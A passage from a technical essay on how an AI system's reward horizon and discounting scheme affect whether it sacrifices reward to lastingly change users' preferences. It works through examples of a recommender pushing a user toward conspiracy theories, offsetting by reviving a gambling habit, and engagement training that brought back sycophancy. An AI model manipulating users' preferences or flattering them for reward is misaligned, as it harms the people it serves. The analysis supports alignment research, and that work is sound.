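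Effects that appear only after the episode have no weight. Training doesn't reward a reply that annoys the user today for helping them next month, or penalise one that pleases them today for harming them next month. If the episode instead covers a conversation of n exchanges, the break-even sacrifice rises to g(n − 1), but effects after the conversation still have no weight.

Developers can include later effects without changing γ or the episode by building a forecast of those effects into the reward. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) did this for Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot, in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*. They trained a model to predict how a user would behave over the next few messages and whether the user would return within a given number of days. They combined 26 of these predictions into a score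 and trained the chatbot to raise it. In a three-week test with about 6,700 users in each group, the share of users who returned rose by 2.15 percentage points after one day and by 2.60 points after seven.

In simulated conversations, aiming only at the user's return raised predicted retention by 0.78 points, about half the 1.54-point gain from the combined score. The forecasts of return hardly differed between candidate replies, so they were little help in choosing one. Aiming only at the user's agreement raised predicted retention by 1.47 points, almost as much as the combined score, but it brought back sycophancy. The simulated users agreed more and wrote shorter messages, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as a sign that the users were disclosing less.

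The horizon of a system's objective therefore depends on what its reward measures as well as on when its episode ends. If the reward depends on whether the user returns next week, training favours replies that make the user want to come back, even if each episode is a single reply. Zhu and colleagues balanced users' returning against signs of therapeutic progress, but they did not measure whether Ash changed what its users wanted. They acknowledge that the same method could be used for a system built purely for engagement.

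## Average reward: why a one-time sacrifice counts for nothing

The break-even sacrifice g(n − 1) grows with the horizon, so we can ask what happens when the horizon has no end. The total reward is then usually infinite, and two infinite totals cannot rank two policies. Average reward avoids this problem by dividing the total by the number of steps and taking the limit as that number grows. (Much of the literature calls this limit the "gain" of a policy. It is not the g used here.)

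Over N steps, shaping at once changes the total by −c + (N − 1)g relative to doing nothing. The change per step is

(−c + (N − 1)g)/N = g − (c + g)/N.

The last term shrinks to zero as N grows, whatever c is. In the closer bargain, where c = 10 and g = 1, doing nothing averages 10 and shaping at once averages 11 − 11/N, which tends to 11. Now raise the sacrifice to a million. The shaping step earns −999,990, and the average over N steps is 11 − 1,000,001/N. The system is behind for the first million steps, but the limit is still 11. For any g above zero, then, the break-even sacrifice is infinite. (Theorem 1 uses the same comparison of averages as a condition, but a finite horizon still has to be long enough to recover the sacrifice.)

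Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, explain the effect in terms of states. A state is transient under a policy if the system eventually leaves it for good, and recurrent if the system keeps returning to it. Average reward depends only on what the system earns in recurrent states. If the system shapes the person's preferences at once, it passes through the state with the original preferences only once, so that state is transient. If the system does nothing, the person never leaves that state, so it is recurrent. Grand-Clément and Petrik note in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) that anything a policy collects in finite time does not affect the average return.

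One-time profits count for nothing too. The reversed bargain, which earns 10 now and loses 1 at every later step, was attractive to a myopic system. Under average reward it is a bad deal, and would be even if the immediate profit were a million. When g is exactly zero, giving up a million for a change that earns nothing afterward ties with leaving the person alone, so the criterion gives no guidance.

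### Any finite delay is free

Under average reward, shaping the person's preferences at the billionth step is as good as shaping them at the first. Suppose the system waits D steps before it shapes them in the closer bargain. Over N steps it earns 10D before the change, 0 at the shaping step and 11 at each remaining step, so its average is 11 − (D + 11)/N. As N grows, this tends to 11 for every D. An exponential discounter or a system with a finite horizon would instead shape at once or not at all.

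Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, claims that the order of rewards doesn't affect their average. This is true if only finitely many rewards change places, but it fails for some infinite rearrangements. The stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … averages ½, but reordering the same ones and zeros as 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, … raises the average to ⅔. Waiting forever is also an infinite change, and it lowers the average to 10 because the system never shapes the person's preferences.

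So waiting one more step never lowers the average reward, but a system that always waits one more step loses the whole gain. Hutter (2006) shows the same problem in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* and summarizes it as "immortal agents are lazy". His example is a one-time reward that grows the longer the agent waits, like the one that Lattimore and Hutter's agent never collected. If the agent's lifetime is known, the best plan is to collect the reward at the last step. As the lifetime grows, that step comes later, and in the limit the agent earns nothing.

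One could stop the endless waiting by allowing only policies that depend on the person's state and not on the date. In the closer bargain, the person's state doesn't change while the system waits, so a deterministic policy of this kind either shapes at once or never does. But a policy that chooses at random can still delay. A system that shapes with probability 0.001 at each step will, on average, do so at about the thousandth step, and its average reward is still 11. We can therefore predict from the criterion that the system will change the person's preferences, but we can't predict when.

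### When the change wears off

All of this assumes that the new preferences last for ever. Suppose instead that they revert with probability q at each step, the fading rate, and that the system must then make the sacrifice again to bring them back. One round consists of a shaping step followed by an average of 1/q steps with the changed preferences. Relative to doing nothing, a round earns g/q − c on average and takes 1/q + 1 steps. Dividing the reward by the time gives the net gain per step:

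(g − qc)/(1 + q).

The sacrifice matters again because it recurs for as long as the rewards do. Shaping the person's preferences is worthwhile only if the sacrifice c is less than g/q, so the break-even sacrifice is finite.

If q = 0.05, the changed preferences last 20 steps on average and the break-even sacrifice in the closer bargain is 20. Since c is 10, a system that keeps renewing the change earns about 0.48 more per step than one that does nothing. If q = 0.2, the changed preferences last five steps on average, the break-even sacrifice is 5, and a system that keeps renewing the change earns about 0.83 less per step than one that does nothing.

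An exponential discounter counts the gain as γg at the next step, when the change is certain to be in place, then as γ²(1 − q)g, because the change survives with probability 1 − q, and so on. The break-even sacrifice is the sum,

γg/(1 − γ(1 − q)).

As γ approaches 1, this break-even sacrifice tends to g/q, the same as under average reward. Being able to make the sacrifice again later doesn't change the threshold, because at break-even a later sacrifice has zero net value. With n steps left before a fixed end, or in a moving window of n steps, the break-even sacrifice is g(1 − (1 − q)^(n−1))/q.

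| Break-even sacrifice when g = 1 | No fading | q = 0.05 | q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 9 | 6.21 | 3.21 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 19 | 9.74 | 3.96 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 99 | 16.64 | 4.76 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.999 | 999 | 19.61 | 4.98 |
| 30 steps at full weight | 29 | 15.48 | 4.99 |
| Average reward | no limit | 20 | 5 |

Fading matters most for systems that weight later reward heavily. At γ = 0.95, a fading rate of 0.05 makes the closer bargain a bad one. With a finite horizon, the same rate raises the number of steps needed from 12 to 15, and at q = 0.2 no horizon is long enough.

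The same upper limit applies to other discount functions. If no later step has more weight than the present one, a single sacrifice can gain at most g + (1 − q)g + (1 − q)²g + …, which equals g/q. Average reward reaches this limit, and every criterion that discounts stays below it.

The largest justified sacrifice is therefore infinite only if the change is certain never to fade. With q = 0.001, it is a thousand times the gain. Longer-lasting changes justify larger sacrifices. *Constructive Alignment* sorts preferences into momentary wants, practical goals, commitments bound up with a person's identity, and abstract values. Wants come and go with hunger or arousal, but values are relatively persistent. If that is right, a system maximising average reward would sacrifice far more to change what someone believes matters than to change what they feel like eating. The paper doesn't estimate how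 fast changes in each layer fade, so the size of the difference is unknown.

A recurring sacrifice can also be worth making indefinitely. In the example where influence was worthwhile only at middling horizons, ten steps of influence gave a total reward of 24, and one further step, with a reward of −10, could restore the person's natural preferences. The total is then 14 over eleven steps, or about 1.27 per step, compared with 1 for inaction. If each round works like the first, repeatedly influencing the person and then restoring their preferences has a higher average reward than inaction.

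### Bringing the sacrifice back as a tie-breaker

Average reward leaves too many policies tied, so mathematicians developed finer criteria to break the ties. One of them, bias optimality, chooses the policy with the highest bias among those with the highest average reward. A policy's bias is the sum of the differences between each reward and the average.

In the closer bargain, shaping at once earns 11 less than the average at the first step and exactly the average afterwards, so its bias is −11. Each step of delay earns 10 instead of 11, which lowers the bias by 1, so a bias-optimal system shapes at once. If it could bring about the same change by sacrificing either 10 or a million, it would sacrifice 10. If g were zero, it would leave the person alone, because inaction would have a bias of 0 and shaping a bias of −c.

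However, the sacrifice counts only between policies with equal average rewards. When g is above zero, the policy of never shaping has a lower average, 10, so it is ruled out before biases are compared. The break-even sacrifice is therefore still infinite.

*Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Schneckenreither, 2020) gives an example of two policies that differ only in timing. The first earns 2, 0, 2, 0, … and the second earns 0, 2, 0, 2, …, so both average 1. The running sums of the differences from the average never converge (they go 1, 0, 1, 0, … for the first policy), so the bias is taken as the average of the running sums, which is ½ for the first policy and −½ for the second. The same method applies to the earlier example, in which influence was optimal at every odd horizon and inaction at every even one. Influence has a bias of 0 and inaction a bias of just over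 −½, so a bias-optimal system influences the person.

*A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) presents a learning algorithm that follows this ordering, maximising average reward first and bias second.

Policies can also tie on bias. The general scheme, n-discount optimality, compares the discounted values of two policies as γ approaches 1. A policy is n-discount optimal if its advantage over every other policy, divided by (1 − γ)^n, has a limit of at least zero from every starting state. The scheme starts at n = −1, which means multiplying the advantage by 1 − γ. In the closer bargain, the discounted advantage of shaping at once over never shaping is gγ/(1 − γ) − c. Multiplying by 1 − γ gives gγ − c(1 − γ), which tends to g. The sacrifice c drops out of the limit, and n = −1 is the same as maximising average reward.

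With n = 0, the advantage is not rescaled, so a finite difference in losses still counts, and the criterion is the same as bias optimality. With n = 1, dividing the advantage by 1 − γ, which is close to zero, magnifies differences in timing. Suppose two campaigns produce the same lasting change, but one loses 8 and then 2, while the other loses 2 and then 8. Their averages and biases are equal. The discounted advantage of losing the 2 first is 6(1 − γ), which tends to zero as γ approaches 1. Dividing by 1 − γ leaves 6, so the campaign that puts off the larger loss ranks higher.

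Blackwell optimality, named after the mathematician David Blackwell, passes all of these tests. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best at every discount factor γ from some critical value below 1 up to, but not including, 1. Such a policy always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. Grand-Clément and Petrik set out the proof. If a policy chooses by state alone, its discounted value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the difference between two such values is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many points. Because there are also finitely many states and deterministic policies, there is a last point below 1 where any ranking can change, and whichever policy is best just above it stays best all the way to 1.

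### No single discount factor will do

No fixed γ below 1 can fully replace average reward. A γ very near 1 gives the same answer for the closer bargain, where the critical discount factor, c/(c + g), is about 0.909. But the critical factor rises with the sacrifice c. With g unchanged, it is about 0.999 if c is 1,000 and about 0.999999 if c is a million. It never reaches 1, but for any γ we choose, a large enough sacrifice raises it above γ.

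*A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) uses discounting as a substitute for average reward, with a carefully chosen γ. Multiplying a discounted total by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average of the rewards, which approaches the true average as γ approaches 1. For shaping at once, this weighted average is 11 − (1 − γ)(c + g), the same as the average over 1/(1 − γ) steps. At γ = 0.99, it is 10.89 when c = 10, close to the true average of 11, but about −9,989 when c is a million.

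A long transition causes the same difficulty as one that requires a sacrifice. Denis describes an agent that can stay where it is for a small reward ε per step, or walk H steps without reward to a place that gives 1 per step forever. The agent prefers to stay whenever ε > γ^H, so it will walk only if γ exceeds the H-th root of ε. With ε = 0.01, that threshold is about 0.955 for a walk of 100 steps and 0.995 for a walk of 1,000. The slow change of preferences discussed under exponential discounting has the same structure, with 10/11 in place of ε.

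Denis proves that even at the right discount factor γ, an almost exact solution may fall short of the best average reward. In the closer bargain at γ = 0.91, just above the critical value, doing nothing is worth 111.11 and shaping at once is worth 111.22. A learning algorithm that misjudges these values by a tenth of one per cent can pick the wrong policy and earn 10 per step for ever instead of 11.

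If a problem's rewards and probabilities are known and are rational numbers, Grand-Clément and Petrik can calculate a discount factor that is guaranteed to be high enough. But the result depends on the numbers in that problem, and nobody knows these in advance for a real person. Dewanto and Gallagher found that even among environments of the same type, the critical discount factor varied with the number of states and the size of the rewards.

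### One-time fines and continuing charges

Suppose a designer tries to discourage a system from changing people's preferences by subtracting a penalty F from its reward each time it does so. This raises the sacrifice from c to c + F, which makes no difference under average reward. A system that would give up a million units of reward to bring about a lasting change would also accept a penalty of a million.

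Under exponential discounting, a fine can deter the system only if it is large enough for the discount factor. In the closer bargain, the fine must be at least 9 at γ = 0.95, 89 at γ = 0.99 and 989 at γ = 0.999. A fine is also more effective when the change fades, because the system incurs it again each time it renews the change. At q = 0.05, a fine of more than 10 deters a system that maximises average reward.

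Unlike a one-time sacrifice, a charge of p at every step for which the change lasts affects the average, because it reduces the gain from g to g − p. If p is at least g, no weighting of time can make up for the sacrifice. If p is smaller, any finite sacrifice is still worthwhile under average reward. With g = 1, for example, a charge of 0.9 leaves a gain of 0.1 per step, and the break-even sacrifice is still infinite. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.99 would now give up at most 9.9, so it would no longer accept the closer bargain.

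Researchers studying side effects have had to choose between these designs, though they had physical damage such as broken vases in mind rather than altered preferences. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract from the reward a penalty for how far the world has moved from a baseline. If the baseline is the world as it would be had the system never acted, the penalty continues for as long as the difference lasts. The system is penalized only once for each change if the baseline instead assumes that it skipped only its latest action.

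Krakovna and colleagues favour a one-time penalty because a continuing one can lead the system to undo its own work. In one of their test environments, a vase is about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt, and the system earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the system, so an intact vase counts as a difference from the baseline, and the penalties continue until the system puts the vase back on the belt to be smashed. They call this offsetting. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), which introduced the version that compares each action with inaction, also justifies it as a way to avoid offsetting.

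For lasting changes in preferences, though, a system that maximises average reward would ignore a one-time penalty. A continuing penalty would deter it, but could also lead to offsetting, where the system undoes a change to stop the penalty. For example, a system that had already earned its reward for helping someone give up gambling would have a reason to bring the habit back. Using the person's starting preferences as the baseline doesn't solve this, and it also risks something like reward lock-in.

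Whether a system loses reward only once also depends on the person. Bob returns to his natural preferences as soon as the system stops influencing him, so every further step of influence differs from inaction at that step. Even a penalty meant to count each change once would therefore apply at every step.

Carroll and colleagues gave their long-horizon recommender a continuing penalty for shifting users' preferences. At each step, they compare how engaging the chosen item is under the user's actual preferences with how engaging it would be under "safe" ones, such as the user's initial preferences. They add up the differences over all steps, so a lasting shift keeps adding to the penalty. They acknowledge that no list of safe shifts will be complete, so the penalty will also fall on some harmless policies.

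The influence budget in *Constructive Alignment* is a hard limit that no gain, however large, can justify exceeding. At every step, it measures the distance between the person's expected preferences under the system's policy and under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The sum of these distances must stay below a budget B. If B is 10, a lasting shift of 0.5 reaches the limit in 20 steps. If the interaction never ends, any lasting shift of a fixed size eventually breaks the limit.

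However, the paper defines the budget over a finite period. If the budget resets each period, it limits only the average shift, so a budget of 10 for every 100 steps permits a permanent shift of 0.1. The second cap limits how far the person may be from the baseline at any one step, although the paper presents it as a limit on the speed of change. Because the measure compares expected preferences, it could also show no shift under a policy that pushed people to one extreme or the other with equal probability.

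### The case for ignoring the transition, and against it

Many tasks, such as monitoring and industrial process control, have no natural end. For these tasks, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* that discounting puts short-term reward ahead of the long-run performance that matters, and that raising γ towards 1 to compensate makes learning slow and unstable. In their experiments on tasks without resets, learning from average reward worked better than competing methods based on discounting. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) also warns against using discounting for never-ending tasks. Its argument depends on averaging discounted values over the states a policy visits.

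Dewanto and Gallagher add that average reward has no discount factor to tune and is closer to how researchers usually measure a trained system's performance. They ask whether it is ethical to run an inferior policy forever because somebody set γ too low. That question is fair for a factory, where a machine might lose a day's output while it adjusts to a better setting and then run for decades, so the lost day hardly matters.

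But their argument assumes an environment in which every state is recurrent under every policy. Average reward then has no transition to ignore, and a policy that maximizes it is automatically Blackwell optimal. A lasting change in someone's preferences breaks this condition, because the person never returns to the original state. Hutter makes the same point about the world in general, using the loss of an arm as an example of an irreversible change.

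The person also has to live through the transition. If the sacrifice is a million points and each step lasts a day, their total score would take more than 2,700 years to catch up with what it would have been without the system. This delay does not affect average reward, because the limit is taken over an infinite future, however long the person lives. Hutter proves that, where both limits exist, average reward equals the limit of the suitably scaled discounted value of the future as judged from later and later dates. By those dates the sacrifice is in the past, and the only scores still to come are those of the person with changed preferences.

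Irreversible changes also make learning harder. Kazemi and colleagues' algorithm is guaranteed to find the best policy if the system can get from any state to any other, except for states it will eventually leave for good whatever it does. Fading preferences can meet this condition, but the closer bargain does not. In that case the person would keep the original preferences if left alone, and can never get them back once they have changed. A system that learns from a single uninterrupted run with that person can find out what the new preferences are worth only by causing the change.

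## Hyperbolic discounting: postponing, starting and abandoning

A system that maximizes average reward has no reason to change a person's preferences on one date rather than another. With hyperbolic discounting, the system has a best date for the change, but that date can move one step later with every step that passes, in which case the system never makes the change.

Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting is a common explanation. It gives a reward t steps away the weight

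d(t) = 1/(1 + kt),

where k is a positive constant and a larger k means less patience. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, explain the dollar example with k = 1 and one step per day. Tomorrow's $110 is then worth only $55 today, so the $100 wins. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so at that distance the larger sum wins.

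Economists often use a simpler form with the weights 1, βγ, βγ², βγ³ and so on. The factor γ is an ordinary discount factor, and the present bias β is an extra factor below 1 that applies equally to all future reward. The sixteen-step example in the opening section put weight 1 on the present and ½ on every later step, so it had β = ½ and γ = 1.

| Steps away | Exponential, γ = 0.95 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.4 | Present bias, β = 0.5, γ = 0.95 |
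|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.714 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.903 | 0.556 | 0.451 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.2 | 0.299 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.003 |

### Why only exponential weights keep a plan

Strotz (1955) showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that if weights depend only on how far in the future a reward is, exponential weights are the only time-consistent ones.

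To see why, suppose a system can have either a reward x at step t or a reward y at step t + 1, and the two are worth the same now, so x·d(t) = y·d(t + 1). One step later, they are worth x·d(t − 1) and y·d(t). If these two values differ, a small enough increase in the reward that will be worth less makes the system prefer that reward now but prefer the other reward one step later.

A time-consistent system must therefore have d(t + 1)/d(t) = d(t)/d(t − 1) for every t ≥ 1. The ratio between neighbouring weights is then a constant, γ, and since d(0) = 1, the weights are 1, γ, γ² and so on.

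Lattimore and Hutter extend the result to systems whose weights also depend on the system's age. Such a system is time-consistent if and only if the weights it uses at any later date are its original weights multiplied by a constant. The proof uses the same kind of choice between two dated rewards. A moving window is not time-consistent, because its weights depend only on how far away a reward is and are not exponential.

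For a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.4, the ratio between neighbouring weights is 0.71 at the first step, 0.91 at the ninth and closer to 1 after that. The system is impatient about the next step and patient about distant ones, so it becomes less patient about any given step as that step approaches.

### No limit on the sacrifice, and no date for it

The weights 1/(1 + kt) shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite. The break-even sacrifice is therefore infinite, as it is under average reward, and any lasting gain eventually outweighs any sacrifice. With k = 0.4 and g = 1, the gain takes 162 later steps to make up for a sacrifice of 10, and about 7 × 10¹⁷ steps to make up for a sacrifice of 100.

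If the new preferences fade at a rate of 0.05, the break-even sacrifice for shaping at once falls to about 4.3.

Totals can be infinite here too, so Lattimore and Hutter consider only environments in which the weighted rewards still to come shrink towards zero. We can still compare two plans that both end in shaping, because they earn the same from some point on, so the difference between their totals is finite.

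The comparison of neighbouring dates works as it did for exponential discounting. Shaping at step τ is better than shaping at step τ + 1 when

(g + c)·d(τ + 1) > c·d(τ).

Putting in the hyperbolic weights and simplifying gives

τ > c/g − 1/k.

So the best plan is to shape at the first step τ that is at least c/g − 1/k, counting the present as τ = 0. In the closer bargain, where c = 10 and g = 1, this threshold is 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 for a system with k = 0.4, so the system plans to shape eight steps from now.

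| Planned date | Value relative to shaping now |
|---|---|
| now | 0 |
| 1 step away | 2.14 |
| 4 steps away | 4.04 |
| 8 steps away | 4.38 |
| 12 steps away | 4.26 |
| 20 steps away | 3.81 |

At the next step, the system repeats the calculation with the same numbers and again gets a delay of eight steps. The date it planned earlier is now only seven steps away, and waiting eight looks slightly better. If it replans at every step, it keeps postponing its plan to shape the person's preferences and never carries it out.

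The system shapes at once only if c/g − 1/k is zero or less, which means c is at most g/k. With k = 0.4 and g = 1, the largest sacrifice it will make now is 2.5, although its break-even sacrifice is infinite. An exponential discounter with γ = 1/(1 + k), here about 0.714, has a break-even sacrifice of exactly g/k. The two limits are equal because whether to act now depends only on comparing this step with the next, and both discounters' weights fall by the same proportion over that step.

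Bob's sacrifice of 110 is only 1.22 times the gain of 90, which is below the threshold for postponing, so a hyperbolic system with k = 0.4 starts showing him conspiracy theories immediately.

The postponement persists even when the sum is finite. Lattimore and Hutter suggest making it finite by raising the hyperbolic weight to a power slightly above 1. With a power of 1.1 and k = 0.4, the break-even sacrifice in the closer bargain is about 24.5. Shaping now is still better than never shaping, but at every step the best date is nine steps away.

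A deadline for shaping the person's preferences can end the delay. Suppose the system can shape them only during the first 30 steps, but the gain would last forever. At step 30 the system must act now or never, so it shapes them. An end to the whole reward stream does not have the same effect, because the gain shrinks as the end approaches. By the time the system can no longer postpone, shaping is not worthwhile.

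### A small bias can be enough

Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, retell the economist George Akerlof's story of a package he meant to post. Each day he put it off until the next, and it went out months later, when a friend offered to send it with a larger shipment. In their version, posting the package costs c once, each day of delay costs x, and a present cost counts b = 1/β times as much as a later one. The sender waits whenever (b − 1)c > x. A present-biased system facing the closer bargain with γ = 1 waits under the same condition, with g in place of x.

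Even a small bias can make the system postpone forever. If γ = 0.95 and β = 0.95, future reward loses only an extra 5%. In the closer bargain, shaping now is worth −10 + 0.95 × 19 = 8.05, and shaping at the next step is worth 0.95 × 0.95 × (−10 + 19) = 8.12. Waiting one step always looks better by 0.07, so the system never acts and gains nothing from a bargain worth 9 to an exponential discounter with the same γ.

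In *Doing It Now or Later*, Rabin and O'Donoghue reach the same conclusion about people. When an activity has an immediate cost, even a small present bias can severely harm someone who doesn't foresee that bias.

This is compatible with another theorem of Lattimore and Hutter's, which guarantees that a system loses little by changing its mind if the differences between the weights it uses at successive steps add up to little. Here each difference is small, but there are so many that, with rewards between 0 and 11, the theorem only limits the loss to about 10.45. The actual loss, by the weights of the first step, is 8.12. The theorem does show that rounding errors in an exponential discount function are harmless.

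Rabin and O'Donoghue also find the opposite problem, that people act too soon when the reward is immediate and the loss comes later. The reversed bargain is an example, with clickbait that gains 10 now and loses 1 at every later step. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, using it now is worth 10 − 9.5 = 0.5, while using it one step later is worth −4.28. The system therefore uses it now and plans never to use it again. If a new chance comes at every step and the losses add up, the system takes every chance, and after 20 steps each of the user's later scores is 20 lower. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.95 would have refused the first chance.

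Present bias therefore makes a system less willing to lose reward to change someone, and more willing to influence them when the reward comes first. But a system that uses pure hyperbolic discounting never accepts a permanent loss for a single gain, because the discount weights sum to infinity.

### Starting and not finishing

So far the system has either changed the person's preferences in one step or left them alone. If the change takes more than one step, the system can also stop partway.

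Suppose the first stage reduces reward by 0.3 and brings no gain by itself. The second stage reduces reward by 10, then brings a gain of 1 per step forever, starting one step later. The system can pause between the stages for any length of time. Let β = 0.5 and γ = 0.95.

If the system starts now and finishes at the next step, it counts:

- the first stage as −0.3
- the second stage as −10 × 0.475 = −4.75
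- the gains as 0.5 × (0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 9.025

The total is 3.975. Doing everything one step later is worth 3.919, and never starting is worth 0. So the system starts.

At the next step, the second stage is in the present and has full weight. Finishing now is worth −10 + 9.5 = −0.5, while finishing one step later is worth 0.475 × (−10 + 19) = 4.275, so the system waits. It faces the same choice at every later step, so it keeps waiting and never collects the gain, having already lost 0.3.

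An exponential discounter with γ = 0.95 starts immediately, because starting now is worth 8.25 and starting one step later is worth 7.84. At the second stage it finishes immediately, because finishing now is worth 9 and waiting is worth 8.55.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) contains a gym example with the same structure. Buying a membership gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and enjoying the results one step later gives 30. Going home at any point gives 0 and ends the episode. The agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1.

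At the start, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than going home, so the agent doesn't use the membership. It gives up instead of postponing because the example offers no chance to exercise later.

Kleinberg and Oren give an example in which present bias is the only discounting. A task has two stages that cost 1 and 4, and finishing it earns 7. With β = ½, the agent initially values the costs at 1 + 2 = 3 and the reward at 3.5, so it starts. After the first stage, it values the remaining cost at 4 and the reward still at 3.5, so it quits. It would have needed a reward of at least 8 to finish.

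In all three cases, the demanding stage comes last. *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) points out that earlier models assumed people finish whatever they begin. The published version (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2008) finds that people start projects without finishing them when the later stages are more demanding.

In the two-stage case, with the second stage's cost fixed at 10, the system starts only if the first stage costs less than about 0.41. If we swap the stages so that the one costing 10 comes first, starting now is worth −1.12 and starting one step later is worth 3.69, so the system never starts. But if someone else completed that first stage, the system would finish the remaining low-cost stage immediately.

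O'Donoghue and Rabin add that people who can choose how to divide the costs tend to choose a division that leads them to start but not finish. Our system also prefers a division it is sure to abandon. Given a total sacrifice of 10.3 to divide between two stages, it ranks the plan with the smallest possible first stage highest, because it gives full weight only to that stage.

A present-biased system is more likely to complete a change split into many small, equal stages than a sudden one, even when the gradual change requires a larger total sacrifice. With β = 0.5, γ = 0.95 and g = 1, the largest single sacrifice the system will make without delay is about 0.9. But it will complete a change that takes fifteen stages of 0.3 each, a total of 4.5, because at every stage continuing now looks slightly better than continuing later. If the change had a sixteenth stage, the system would never begin.

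### What an unfinished change leaves behind

In the calculation above, the person goes back to scoring each step at 10 after the first stage, so stopping there does no further harm. Real preferences may not recover this way. An assistant that stopped partway could leave Alice uneasy about her fast food without having taught her to like anything else.

Suppose that after the first stage the person scores every step 0.1 lower than before until the second stage is complete. The system still starts, because its plan goes from one stage to the next without a pause. It then waits, because each further step of delay lowers the total by only 0.1. After 100 steps of waiting, the gain has not begun, and the person's total is 10.3 lower than it would have been without the system. Completing both stages would have lowered it by the same amount. The system would finish only if the loss exceeded 4.775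 per step.

The person did not want this outcome, and it was not the system's best plan at any step. A designer who looked only at the system's plans would not find it.

If the half-changed preferences fade, the system may start again. With a fading rate of 0.05, the person stays half-changed for an average of 20 steps and then returns to the original preferences. The same plan is then attractive to the system again, so it repeats the first stage and stops. It loses 0.3 about once every 21 steps and repeatedly puts the person through the start of the same campaign.

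Stopping early can also protect a person, for example when the system keeps postponing a second stage that would have made them a conspiracy theorist. But the first stage may already have done the harm. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the articles that polarised users were the ones they were less likely to click on, so a recommender that stopped partway through would leave its users partly polarised.

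### Systems that foresee their changes of mind

The system in the two-stage case is naive, meaning it plans as if it would keep its present ranking of the later steps. A sophisticated system predicts its changes of mind and accounts for them. A committed system, which Skalse and Abate call resolute, keeps using the weights it had at the start.

Evans and colleagues show that programs for naive and sophisticated agents differ only slightly. When a naive agent predicts the choice it will make three steps from now, it assumes it will weigh rewards then as it does now, so it treats a reward available at that step as three steps away. A sophisticated agent resets that delay to zero, because the reward will be immediate when it makes the choice.

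In the two-stage case, the sophisticated system reasons backwards from the second stage. Finishing there is worth −0.5, while waiting is worth at least 0 whatever happens later, so no later self will finish. Starting would therefore lose 0.3 and gain nothing, so the system does not start. The committed system starts and then finishes at the next step, because by its original weights the sacrifice of 10 still counts as 4.75.

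| System | First stage | Second stage | Result, valued at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | does it | does it | 8.25 |
| Present-biased, naive | does it | puts it off for ever | −0.3 |
| Present-biased, sophisticated | does not do it | never reaches it | 0 |
| Present-biased, committed | does it | does it | 3.975 |

The gym example follows the same pattern. Skalse and Abate's naive agent buys the membership and goes home, the sophisticated one goes home without buying it, and the committed one buys it and exercises. They also prove that the three definitions give the same policies under exponential discounting.

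A sophisticated system has another option if it can bind its later choices. Strotz described both remedies. An agent can commit to its future choices in advance or, failing that, choose the best plan among those it will actually follow. In our case, a device that guaranteed the second stage would raise the result from 0 to 3.975. If the offer were open only now, the system would give up as much as 3.975 in value for the device. For a recommender, the device might be a fixed course of lessons that it cannot interrupt once the user has enrolled.

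But buying the device is itself an immediate cost, so if the offer stays open and the price is above about 0.11, the system prefers to postpone the purchase to the next step.

Evans and colleagues give an example in which commitment requires a different sacrifice. Alice (not the one with the diet) and Beth both want to eat at a vegetarian café, and the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. Alice is naive, takes the short route and ends up in the doughnut shop. Beth is sophisticated and takes a longer route to avoid it.

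Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, prove in a general model of multi-stage tasks that a sophisticated agent never starts towards a goal and then gives up. If the goal must be reached, a sophisticated agent incurs at most b = 1/β times the minimum cost, while a naive agent's cost can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

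Foresight helps when the task is to reach a goal at the least cost, but it can hurt when the task is to collect rewards along the way. In the second case, the naive agent always collects at least a fraction β of the best possible total, while the sophisticated one may collect an exponentially small share.

Kleinberg and colleagues also find that a larger reward can make a sophisticated agent refuse a task that it would have completed for a smaller one. The larger reward can make a later self willing to take a new path that the present self may find too burdensome. The criteria in the earlier sections each had a single threshold, so raising g could only make shaping more attractive. A sophisticated present-biased system facing a complicated task may have no such threshold, because its willingness to act can switch on and off many times as the reward rises.

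A system may also know that it has a present bias but underestimate it. In the two-stage case, where the true β is 0.5, a system that believes its β is 0.96 expects to finish the second stage as soon as it gets there, so it starts and then stops, as the naive system does. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, agents that underestimate their bias can do as badly as fully naive ones, but overestimating it is much less dangerous.

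### How long a sophisticated system waits

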